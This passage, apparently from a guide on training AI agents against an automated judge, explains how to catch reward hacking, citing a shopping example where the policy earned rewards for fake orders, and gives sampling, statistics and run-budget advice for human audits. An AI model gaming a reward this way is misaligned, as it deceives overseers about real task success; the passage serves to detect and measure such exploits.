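An exploit can grow unnoticed while test results are good. In the shopping example, real success rose while most rewards went to fake orders. People should therefore label a sample of the runs that the judge rewarded at several fixed points in training. The sample should include some rejected runs so that the labellers can't infer the verdict. The rejected runs may also reveal valid routes that the policy is learning to avoid.

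Some wrong rewards do more damage than others. In a group of eight runs, a rewarded run has an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only one rewarded, but only +0.38 if seven are rewarded. If the builder samples rewarded runs with probability proportional to their advantage, the share of failures in the sample estimates the share of reinforcement that goes to failed runs.

A sample of 50 rewarded runs is enough to catch a collapse but not a slow rise in failures. If 5 of the 50 turn out to be failures, the true share is probably between 3% and 22%. The silently logged checks from the previous section are better for detecting a slow rise, because they cover every run on the tasks that have them.

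The full design needs 15 training runs, with five seeds for each of the three arms. Training a smaller agent lowers the cost, although a larger one may find exploits that the smaller one didn't. If the budget is still too tight, the builder can drop the checks-everywhere arm, which isn't needed to decide whether to use the judge.
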